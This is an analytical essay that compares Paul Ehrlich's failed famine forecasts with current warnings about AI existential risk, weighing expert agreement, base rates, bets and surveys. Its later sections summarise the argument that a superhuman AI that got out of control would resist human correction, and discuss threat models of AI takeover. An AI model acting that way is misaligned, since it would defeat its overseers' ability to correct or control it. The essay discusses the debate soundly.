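People also care what others think of them, and a striking story often persuades them more than a table of figures does. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds a theory on both facts. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, talk about a danger makes examples easier to recall, so the danger seems more likely and more people talk about it. Some join in because they assume others know better. Others join in, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they want approval.

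Kuran and Sunstein's own cases include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, and Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. They call people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". These people may have selfish or generous motives, and some work in government.

Ehrlich began the first chapter of *The Population Bomb* with a taxi ride through a crowded Delhi slum on a hot night. He wrote that he came to understand the population explosion emotionally that night. Delhi had about 2.8 million people at the time and Paris about 8 million, according to Smithsonian magazine's history of the book. The crowd Ehrlich saw was evidence of poverty, but he could learn very little from it about birth rates or harvests.

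Merchant recounts that Reimert Ravenholt, the head of the US government's population office, asked for public pressure to raise his budget, and that Hugh Moore and William Draper founded the Population Crisis Committee in response. In 1968 their newspaper advertisements had headlines such as "Have you ever been mugged?" and "This is the crime explosion". Moore and Draper mainly wanted money for birth control abroad, but thought Americans would care more about trouble at home. Moore also posted copies of Ehrlich's book to his supporters.

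However, an availability cascade can form around a real danger. Kuran and Sunstein count the campaign against smoking among their examples and say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. The advertisements show that campaigners manipulated public fear of population growth, but we need other evidence to judge whether that growth was dangerous.

Four tests help distinguish copying from a reasonable response to that evidence: whether there were independent lines of evidence, whether the people closest to the subject agreed, how believers answered dissenters, and whether views changed when the evidence changed.

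### Were there independent lines of evidence?

The evidence for population growth came from independent sources. Census offices in dozens of countries counted their own people, so a mistake in Brazil's census could not affect India's. In countries that registered births and deaths, the registers provided a separate check.

The evidence about hunger was real but less varied. Most writers took their figures from the US Department of Agriculture or the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and India's two failed monsoons strongly affected the recent numbers. Agreement among writers therefore added little evidence, even when they had studied the figures separately.

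The evidence that population growth kept countries poor was much thinner. A US National Research Council working group wrote in *Population Growth and Economic Development* (1986) that the costs of population growth had "seemed self-evident", so researchers had not studied them much and governments had relied on "commonsense impressions". India started its national family planning programme in 1952, six years before Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover published their simulation of its economy, one of the first systematic studies. According to Merchant, Moore's pamphlet inspired that study. The pamphlet did not determine Coale and Hoover's calculations, but people who cited the pamphlet and the study as independent warnings were overcounting the evidence.

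The prediction of mass famine by a fixed date had the weakest support. Ehrlich got the general argument from Vogt, who, like Osborn, had got it from Burch and Pendell. Ehrlich added recent harvest figures and the opinions of several specialists, but no separate body of research had established that farmers could not catch up in the next ten years.

### Did those closest to the subject agree?

The answer depends on the claim, because each claim had different experts. Demographers knew most about population growth, and by the 1960s nearly all agreed that it was fast. Agricultural economists knew most about the food supply, and those at the US Department of Agriculture expected widespread undernourishment in poor countries but also a world grain surplus in 1980. Plant scientists were divided. William Paddock expected famine by 1975, while Norman Borlaug thought the new crops had given the world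 about thirty more years.

The specialists whose views are on record mostly disagreed with Ehrlich about famine by a particular date or had never made such a forecast. This is roughly what one would expect from a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein observe that people with a lot of information of their own may keep their views while everyone else follows the crowd. The scientists who signed declarations and protests were mostly physicists, chemists and biologists, who had little information of their own about Indian farming.

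A less flattering explanation for the demographers' resistance is that they had their own theory of overpopulation and their own programmes to defend. In 1970 an internal memorandum at the Population Council described Zero Population Growth, the group Ehrlich had helped to found, as "a cult paying lip service to ecology". Merchant found the memorandum in the archives, and the public could not have read it in 1970. The demographers' criticism could still be right, but their professional rivalry is a reason not to treat them as neutral judges.

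In the cascade model, people learn only from decisions they can see, so doubts that demographers voiced mainly to each other could do little to stop a cascade outside the profession.

### How were dissenters answered?

Some of the answers were insults. In 1949 Burch dismissed demographers who expected slower population growth as "small-fry academics led by foreign born scientists". Ehrlich similarly mocked the "professional optimists".

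Ehrlich could also argue properly, as he did about farmland and the new wheat. Against Barry Commoner, who blamed pollution on new production methods, he and the physicist John Holdren developed a formula in 1971:

I = P × A × T

Here I is environmental impact, P is population, A is affluence (consumption per person) and T is the damage per unit of consumption. If a pollutant increases fivefold while the population grows by 40%, A × T rises about 3.6-fold. Commoner could correctly say that most of the increase came from consumption and technology, and Ehrlich could correctly say that without population growth the pollutant would have risen only about 3.6-fold. Merchant points out that the formula expresses a theory, not an empirical finding. It treats the three factors as separate and cannot show whether a change in one causes a change in another.

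The economist Julian Simon received a more careful answer, from a National Research Council working group rather than from Ehrlich. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), Simon argued that larger populations stimulate invention, trade and investment, making people richer in the long run. The working group commissioned seventeen papers on population and development. It accepted that scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to find substitutes and better methods, but concluded that these adjustments were too small to offset the harm from having less land and equipment per worker. It also noted that poor countries could improve their markets and farm research without waiting for population growth to push them into it. The group treated Simon's dissent as a field should, but it did so after the famine forecasts had already failed.

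### Did views change when the evidence did?

Economists came to expect a smaller economic benefit from lower birth rates. A 1971 report for the National Academy of Sciences calculated that if the birth rate in poor countries fell from about 40 to 30 per 1,000, income per person would grow a third faster. That meant nearly one extra percentage point of growth a year, or roughly 30% more income after thirty years. The 1986 National Academies report estimated that a fall of the same size, from 37 to 27, would add half a point a year, or 16% more income after thirty years, which was about half the earlier estimate.

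The newer figure came from a simple model in which a workforce that is 1% smaller produces only about 0.5% less, because each worker has more land and equipment. The working group warned that the model left out effects in both directions, such as better schooling in smaller families and less pressure to improve farming. It called the overall benefit "comparatively modest" and thought markets, property rights and government policy mattered more. It was also sceptical of severe legal limits on births.

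When the working group wrote this, population growth outside China had hardly slowed, from 2.5% a year in the late 1960s to 2.4% in the early 1980s. But over the previous 25 years poor countries had reached record levels of income, literacy and life expectancy, and comparisons between countries showed no link between population growth and the growth of income per person. The economists had therefore changed their minds about the effects of population growth while most of it was still going on. Kelley (1986), in *The Population Explosion*, a lecture to American plant pathologists, called the new view "revisionist".

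*Can There Be Too Much Human Capital?*, an economics chapter written after the 1992 Rio environment conference, complains that people ignored the 1986 report apart from reviews in a few scholarly outlets.

In October 1993, representatives of the world's science academies met in New Delhi to discuss population. Their statement called for zero population growth "within the lifetime of our children" (IAP, 1994). Fifty-eight academies signed it, including those of India, China, Bangladesh and the United States. Seven years earlier, the US academy's research council had found that population growth had only modest economic effects.

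The statement was mainly about damage to nature and the report was mainly about income, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. The academies had also dropped the most extreme parts of the older alarm. They forecast no famine, insisted on voluntary family planning and wanted to end coercion. They were also right about population size. They warned that even in the most optimistic scenarios, population would peak at 7.8 billion in the middle of this century, and it has already passed 8 billion.

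They were less careful about food. The statement said that food production from land and sea had "declined relative to world population growth" over the previous decade. This was true of grain, whose production per person had been falling since the mid-1980s, but food production as a whole had grown faster than population.

Fifty-eight signatures are also weaker evidence than fifty-eight separate studies. The New Delhi meeting, known as the Science Summit on World Population, grew out of earlier statements by British, American and Swedish academies, and the signatories endorsed a common text. If the academies' errors had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, all 58 together would provide less evidence than five independent academies. The African Academy of Sciences, one of the fifteen academies that organised the meeting, is missing from the list of signatories, although Africa had the world's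 fastest-growing population.

Ehrlich changed little. *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism* (Defant, 2026) quotes him as saying in a 2015 documentary that his language would now be "even more apocalyptic". He was milder in the Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*, saying he would give some things in the book a "different emphasis". He added that a scientist who still believes exactly the same things after fifty years must be in a dull field. That is a sensible principle, but stating it is far from admitting that the central forecast was wrong.

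Some of his colleagues were still reluctant to say so after his death. On 18 November 2026, the US journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute to him. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objects that the tribute called him a "visionary" and gave *The Population Bomb* just one paragraph, which put "failed predictions" in quotation marks and attributed the words to critics. The tribute also left out his support for forced sterilisation. Bolt (2026) had complained about it two days earlier in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, on the conservative website Townhall.

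Demsas is right about the quotation marks, because they make a plain fact look like an accusation. The article's title goes too far, because Ehrlich's work on coevolution has lasted and his population figures were sound. Demsas also implies that India's sterilisation campaign carried out Ehrlich's policy, although Indian politics explains it much better. A tribute by admirers is weak evidence of what scientists in general think, but it does show that a leading journal could publish an account of Ehrlich's life in 2026 without saying clearly that his most famous forecast had failed.

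The belief that population is the main problem has also outlasted its support among specialists. In *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?* (Prickly Paradigm Press), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes recalls that when people asked climate scientists what to do about global warming, they used to answer "Address population growth". Oreskes thought this made no sense, because burning fossil fuels is the main cause. A simple information cascade should have broken long before then. Social pressure may explain some of the persistence, but it is at least as likely that many natural scientists sincerely believe, from studying other species, that growing numbers must eventually do serious harm, and no single harvest or price could change their minds.

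### The best case for each side

Defenders of the alarm can point to the evidence available in 1967. Population was growing about as fast as it ever had, and Bengal's great famine had happened only 24 years earlier. India had just needed huge food imports from a shrinking American surplus to get through two failed monsoons, and the new wheat had not yet been proven across Asia. Bangladesh did suffer a famine in 1974.

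Suppose that someone in 1967 had put the chance of a famine killing ten million people in South Asia within a decade at one in five, and someone else had put it at one in twenty. No such famine happened. The first estimate gave that outcome an 80% chance and the second gave it 95%, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of only about 1.2. One case like this cannot show who judged better. Even the lower estimate would have justified spending heavily on farm research and grain stores.

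The case for herding is that people adopted the alarm from one another. A few popular writers borrowed the argument from each other, and famous scientists endorsed it in fields they had never studied. Economists later found that population growth harmed development much less than they had thought, but most of the people who had been alarmed took no notice. If the alarm had mainly been a response to evidence, the people who had relied on that evidence should have lost the most confidence in it, and Ehrlich should have lost a great deal.

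Both cases are strong because they are mostly about different claims.

### Growth, risk and certainty

The belief that population was growing fast was true and well founded, even if some people copied it from others. It rested on independent counts, the specialists shared it, and the UN's projections for 2000 turned out to be accurate.

The belief in a serious risk of famine was reasonable too, although the evidence was less varied and experts disagreed about the size of the risk. Much of the agreement came from people looking at the same bad harvests. Blaming the danger mainly on population growth was less reasonable. Bad weather explained most of India's shortfall in 1965–66, and the National Academies report traced the Bengal and Bangladesh famines largely to labourers' loss of buying power and to hoarding. Population growth could make such crises worse, but many people accepted that it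 was the main cause, a plausible explanation that few had tested.

Even in 1968, it was unreasonable to be certain that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. That certainty spread because of a best-seller, television and Ehrlich's standing as a scientist, and few specialists in food or population are on record as sharing it. The episode is a much better example of the public mistaking a famous scientist's view for that of his profession than of experts herding. Ehrlich also had reasons for doubt, since his own book discussed both the promising new grain and the optimists' forecast.

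## Why do sceptics of AI risk cite the case, and what is the reply?

People who compare the two alarms rarely mention how many specialists disagreed with Ehrlich. They usually treat his forecast as the view of experts in general and conclude that experts who worry about AI may be just as wrong.

Archie McKenzie made the comparison in March 2023, in Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had just written in *Time* that building a superhumanly intelligent AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. McKenzie opened with Ehrlich's remark that "the end will come" within fifteen years, and suggested readers could easily take it for Yudkowsky's. He thought both men had staked too much of their reputations on their forecasts to question them.

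James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of false panics. In his CSIS essay *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he writes of the people who give the warnings, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not." He spends most of the essay explaining their beliefs, which he blames on films about nuclear war, lost faith in government and an internet that rewards frightening stories. Those explanations could all be true and AI could still be dangerous. Lewis grants that one technology, nuclear weapons, threatened humanity's existence.

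The comparison came up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years training large models there and at OpenAI (Duncan, 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over (quoted in Doyle, 2026, *Will AI kill us all?*). Three days after the resignation, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed a shorter version, "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", above old warnings by Ehrlich and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. The short version presents what Coxon said his colleagues believed as a flat claim of his own, though the editorial quotes him properly a few lines later.

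The editorial's other examples also need qualifying. Thunberg's five years, even as the editorial quotes them, are a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not a date for extinction. President Carter said in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s, but only if consumption kept growing by 5% a year.

Some academics make similar comparisons. The political scientist John Mueller lists failed prophecies of world war in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, links Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth* to forecasts about AI in *The Doom Franchise* (2026), which he wrote for a graduate seminar on forecasting.

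These writers combine several arguments that can succeed or fail separately. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophy paper, handles a similar mixture by reconstructing each argument without asking which critic holds all of it. The same approach makes sense for the comparison with Ehrlich.

### How speculation becomes prophecy

Ben Landau-Taylor gives the most careful version of the comparison in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He dates the popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the end of the First World War. In the 1860s intellectuals had worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. After 1918 nearly everyone who wrote about public affairs feared that the next war would end civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming.

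By his account, these fears develop in much the same way:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Enough radioactive cobalt, spread over the whole Earth, really would kill everyone outside a shelter.
2. Some of them describe vividly how this could happen within a decade or two. This takes weaker assumptions, but careful writers say so and call the result a scenario.
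3. Campaigners, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. The public learns that respected experts are worried, but not exactly what they claim.
4. After twenty or thirty years without a disaster, most people lose interest. Nobody announces that the danger has passed.

Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is usually to conclude that something possible will happen soon. His AI examples include *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario whose title many readers took as a prediction. Its authors added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

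This account only partly fits Ehrlich. Television coverage left out the caveats in his later chapters, but he had stated the forecast without qualification on the first page. Popular writers such as Vogt had also made the argument before most of the research existed.

A true warning could spread in the same way, from specialists to campaigners to a public that never hears the details. Landau-Taylor accepts this and says that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits. His estimate that fears fade after twenty or thirty years also depends partly on which fears he counts, because a fear that comes true sooner has no time to fade. The fear of a more destructive war came true after about twenty years, although civilisation survived.

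### Do predictions of doom usually fail?

The sceptics' simplest argument is that people have always predicted disaster and have nearly always been wrong. *We Are Always Doomed Because Scared People Demand to Be Saved* (2026), by the conservative columnist David Strom, lists fourteen supposed false alarms, including overpopulation, peak oil and nuclear winter. But the list also includes pandemics, fascism, wildfires and hurricanes, all of which have killed many people.

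In *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy makes a better case for some scepticism. People enjoy stories about the end of the world, so they may believe them more than the evidence supports. In a May 2012 poll, one in seven people around the world said the end was near, and 8% named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. But hardly anyone took out large loans expecting never to repay them. Levy concludes that it is fair to discount warnings of doom somewhat, but much less when they come from scientists who have good evidence and act on it.

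A track record also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how often a kind of claim proves true. Every prediction of human extinction that has come due has failed, but nobody would be alive to record a success. Ehrlich's main forecast doesn't belong in that class, because he predicted hundreds of millions of deaths, not the end of humanity. It does belong among predictions of mass death, but that class also includes the predictions of people who foresaw the Second World War.

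Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objected in 2024 that one failed warning shows almost nothing. He compared the sceptics' argument to saying that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin until these had harmed many people, and he asked how anyone knows that AI is not more like those.

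Some of the mocked warnings were right. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and the blogger algon33 points out that they sometimes did. Machines also put textile workers out of work, as the workers had predicted. algon33 thinks the benefits were worth it, but that doesn't make the warnings false.

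Alexander's objection can be put into numbers. Let *s* be the share of serious warnings that come true, and suppose a listener starts with no idea what it is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The expected value of *s* is then 1/2. If the listener hears about one warning drawn at random, and it failed, low values of *s* become more likely in proportion to 1 − *s*. The new expected value is

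∫ s(1 − s) ds / ∫ (1 − s) ds = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

But the listener learns nothing about *s* if the speaker went looking for a failed warning. History contains thousands of warnings, so the speaker would find a failure whether *s* was 10% or 90%.

| What the listener learns | Expected share of warnings that come true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| One random warning failed | 1/3 |
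| One warning failed, and there was an even chance that the speaker went looking for a failure | 4/9 |
| A speaker who went looking for a failure found one | 1/2 |
| Fourteen random warnings all failed | 1/16 |

Alexander is right about the overpopulation case, which sceptics cite because its predictions failed. The same reasoning applies to his own examples, since he chose tobacco and leaded petrol because they turned out to be harmful. Nobody starts from complete ignorance, and someone who already knows how fifty random warnings turned out would barely change their estimate after hearing about one more.

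A fair test would take a survey of past warnings, and it would need several things:

- A rule for finding warnings without knowing how they turned out, such as taking every one made to a particular legislature over fifty years.
- A minimum standard of expertise and of predicted harm, so that a panel of epidemiologists does not count the same as a doomsday cult.
- A scoring rule fixed in advance, including for warnings that were partly right.
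- A way to treat warnings that people acted on, since the action may have prevented the harm.
- A matching count of disasters that few people saw coming, to show whether needless panic is more common than neglect.

Past predictions of doom would be hard to score, as those made before the Second World War show. The British politician Stanley Baldwin said in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, which Mueller counts as a failed prediction. Landau-Taylor credits people who feared the bombing of cities with foreseeing the form it would take but not its effects. Alexander lists the war among the prophecies of mass death that came true.

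Lewis's essay raises the same problem. He says a pundit who predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions was wrong, because Covid killed seven million. But seven million includes only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was close to right.

Alexander describes a proper tally of past alarms as "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'". Partial attempts have produced opposite results. In 2011 the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who doubted the case for alarm about global warming, judged that none of 26 past alarms they considered similar to it had come true. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and two colleagues examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and judged that few were really false.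 Neither group chose its cases at random, so neither result gives a base rate for warnings in general.

### Are the experts copying one another?

McKenzie complains that an "agonizing number" of intelligent people take Yudkowsky seriously, as others once took Ehrlich. Strom suspects that professional people repeat the fears of the powerful because they see that it helps their careers. Duncan argues that the community that grew up around Yudkowsky has a history of salvation stories and abusive experiments, and that this matters now that its former members are asking the public to trust them about AI.

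Landau-Taylor's complaint is more technical. Researchers such as Katja Grace have collected many specialists' predictions of when superhuman AI will arrive. Averaging predictions improves them only if the individual predictions contain some information, and he cites work by the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock to argue that these don't. Correlated errors would make the problem worse, because a thousand opinions with correlated errors can contain no more information than a few independent ones.

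Even if the experts who fear AI are copying one another, sceptics still need to answer their arguments. The overpopulation case is also a poor example of such copying. Levy notes that relatively few experts said they were convinced by Ehrlich, and even fewer acted as if they were. He thinks it is probably too soon to say whether the experts who fear AI are responding to good evidence.

Levy judges whether people sincerely hold a belief by whether they act on it when doing so goes against their own interests. Coxon passes this test because he gave up a job at a leading AI company, and he had seen first-hand at work how such companies train their models. But he reported that many of his colleagues were afraid, and a reader can't tell from this whether they had reached that view independently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's announcement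 spread when so many earlier warnings had not. A dramatic resignation attracts attention but adds little evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

Recht points to another source of overlap. He says scenarios like *AI 2027* get their material from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives. Anyone who cites the scenario and the executives as separate authorities is therefore counting some opinions twice.

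But Recht also calls the scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", because companies are spending enormous sums to build what they describe. This weakens the comparison with Ehrlich, who had no part in growing India's food. An engineer's prediction of what their own company will build deserves more weight than a prediction of Indian harvests by Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist. The engineer is a less reliable guide to whether the result would kill people, because nobody has built a superhuman AI and observed what it does.

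### Will human ingenuity find a way?

McKenzie says Ehrlich failed because people "can innovate out of resource scarcity". Edgy Optimist's obituary essay *False Prophets of Doom* gives the example of American maize, whose yield rose from about 70 bushels an acre in 1970 to more than 170 today. Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World Redux* (2025) adds that pollution has fallen sharply in rich countries over the past fifty years and that raw materials have become cheaper.

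This argument is strong for food and metals, because high prices reward anyone who finds more of them or a substitute. Farmers can also recover from a failed crop variety, since they lose one harvest and can plant something else the next season.

The overpopulation case is weaker as a reason to ignore warnings, because people often needed warnings before they applied their ingenuity. Landau-Taylor's own examples of problems solved include smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. Engineers invented the filters and substitutes, but companies adopted them largely because governments made them, after people had complained about the harm. Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to," but for society to decide that, someone must first believe the innovation is dangerous.

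Yudkowsky replies that people would get no second chance with a superhuman AI. As Landau-Taylor summarises the view, researchers would have to match the AI's goals to human ones on the first try, because a system that got out of control would not let anyone correct it. If so, humanity's centuries-long record of solving problems by trial and error is a poor guide to the outcome. That record is much more encouraging if AI goes wrong in small ways first and people can fix those problems as they appear.

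McKenzie doubts that an AI could ever become so hard to beat. Yudkowsky often compares humanity to a child playing chess against a computer. McKenzie answers that chess, unlike the real world, has fixed rules, and a program can practise it millions of times. He also thinks that extra intelligence may bring diminishing advantages. One of his readers replied that the fixed rules and practice explain why computers mastered chess first, but not why they would never master anything messier. The reader added that diminishing returns would protect people only if they set in at about the level of the cleverest humans, and that nothing about the human brain suggests such a limit. Brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, constraints that computers don't share.

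Even Edgy Optimist, the obituary essay, says of human inventiveness that "You can't rely on that happening", though it adds that forecasters must take such a persistent pattern into account. That position is reasonable, and it supports lowering the estimate of the danger, but not to zero.

### Do drastic remedies do more harm than the danger?

McKenzie blames fear of overpopulation for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and he expects fear of AI to do harm as well. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. McKenzie called it "ethically ruinous", because AI could help to discover medicines and people who needed them would die if they were delayed. He was more alarmed by Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to track the sale of AI chips and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

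Lewis has more ordinary laws in mind. He fears that rules written in a panic would hold back economic growth, and that poorer people would lose more from this than the well-off.

History supports the general worry, because Ehrlich was not the only prominent person to propose harsh measures. According to Human Progress, Sicco Mansholt, a senior European official in the early 1970s, wanted heavy taxes on inessential goods, financial penalties for large families and diplomatic pressure on poor countries to limit their populations.

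However, a danger can be real even if the remedy proposed for it is bad. India's sterilisation campaign would have been just as cruel if famine had been coming. Some remedies also deserve less suspicion than others. Voluntary family planning did far less harm than compulsion, and a six-month pause is a much smaller step than an air strike.

McKenzie gives no figure for how many people would die because of a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a million would. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it took, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,300. Calculations of this kind are dangerous because a large enough predicted disaster makes the threshold look easy to meet, so a guess that a measure would help even slightly can justify almost anything. In 1968 someone who believed that hundreds of millions were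 about to starve could have defended compulsory sterilisation in the same way. Sterilisation would certainly have done harm, but it would have prevented starvation only if the forecast was right and the remedy worked.

An alarm can also do harm by attracting people to the thing it warns about. Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky's predictions of superhuman AI inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to found the companies now trying to build it. If so, the warnings helped create the danger, which is nearly the opposite of a self-defeating prediction. Sceptics who think the danger is imaginary can hardly make this argument, but people who believe the danger is real should take it seriously.

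### When would believers admit they were wrong?

McKenzie ends with a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich: "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before you conclude that your reason for expecting it was wrong? McKenzie wants to know the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit error. Ehrlich never did, and McKenzie predicts that Yudkowsky won't either.

Critics disagree about whether believers in AI doom say when it will happen. Strom says they always put the disaster a few years away, close enough to frighten people but too far off for the prediction to be checked soon. Landau-Taylor says Yudkowsky avoids dates on principle. Mueller objects that people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade will be able to claim that they were "90 percent right" if nothing happens.

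Mueller is correct that one such forecast is nearly impossible to refute. Thirty unrelated forecasts of disaster by the same person, at 10% each, would be easier to test. If those probabilities were right, the chance that none of the disasters happened would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, so a record of no disasters would discredit the forecaster. Repeating a warning about AI thirty times doesn't allow the same test, because it is still one forecast.

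A danger can be real even if no one can predict when it will strike, as with earthquakes. But someone who gives a warning should be able to say what would count against it, and asking them to bet is one way to make them do so.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings after the world ended, so Caplan gave him $100 in advance to use in the meantime. If AI has not ended the world by the deadline, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

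Caplan wins the bet if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if machines have taken permanent control of it. The bet therefore covers only part of what AI doom means, and only until 2030.

The bet is also weaker evidence of either man's beliefs than it seems, because it is partly a loan. Doubling money in thirteen years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017. He would then break even at a 65% chance of having to pay (100/155), or a 35% chance of doom. The bet favours Caplan at any lower chance of doom, so it can't show whether he puts it at 30% or at one in a million. If Yudkowsky could borrow only at 5.5% above inflation, he could accept the terms even if he expected no disaster. Caplan called it mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below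 that level, and another economist, Scott Sumner, asked how it differed from any other loan.

Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the bet as a firm statement of his beliefs. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak by having him bet on the world's survival.

In 2026 Caplan made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to cause a catastrophe soon. Caplan says he paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Because the bet runs for less than four years, Colbourn breaks even only if the chance of doom by that date is about 46%, again assuming he could borrow at 2%. Caplan admits that AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, so believers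 should find the second bet more attractive than the first.

Caplan adds that he has never met a believer who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years, as he thinks a sincere one would. This is a weak test. Someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at one in five still sees a four in five chance of having to repay the loan. Money is also much less appealing as a prize if there is little time to spend it, and a borrower who sets it aside to repay the debt doesn't get to enjoy it. Few people who feared nuclear war in the 1960s seem to have borrowed heavily either, and Lewis accepts that they feared something real.

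A bet can also depend on a condition instead of a date. One of Caplan's readers reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI whose goals do not match human ones and the world survives. Leaving interest aside, the bet makes sense for him only if he thinks that outcome has less than a 1% chance. These terms are much closer to his actual claim, which is about what will happen once such a machine exists. They also answer part of McKenzie's question, because living alongside an unaligned superintelligence would prove Yudkowsky wrong, even though the passing of a particular date would not. But nobody can collect until someone builds one, and people might then argue about whether its goals differed from ours.

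Testing an earlier step in the argument avoids some of these problems. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's wager with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy but is undecided about whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if one of several dramatic changes, such as an enormous rise in world output, happens by the end of 2044, and he trusts Caplan to judge whether it has. If Caplan wins, Karnofsky will have been wrong by a date he agreed to in advance, though AI might still be dangerous later.

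## How alike are the two cases?

Ehrlich made forecasts outside his own field, and he underestimated how quickly farmers could grow more food. His failure counts against warnings about AI only to the extent that those warnings have similar faults.

### Who gives the warnings?

Many of the people who warn about AI also build it. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that described "a real risk" that once AI did the research, it would improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow this work. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Willison (2026), including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter gives no date or death toll, and in that respect it resembles the National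 Academy of Sciences' 1963 report much more than the first page of *The Population Bomb*.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training AI on human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon (reported in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

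Nobody seems to have polled agricultural economists about famine in 1968, but several surveys have asked AI researchers about disaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad, and roughly two-thirds thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI. These results are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of such a disaster at 5% has good reason to want a slowdown.

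The percentages are not very reliable. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but it didn't give a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Grace, who has run the survey four times since 2016, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate its methods. But better sampling can't fix this inconsistency, because it comes from how people answer the questions.

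Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data supports estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Shendruk's example is Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The objection is reasonable, but a few lines later Shendruk gives the deadline as 2030, about six years too early, much as people dropped Ehrlich's caveats when they repeated his predictions.

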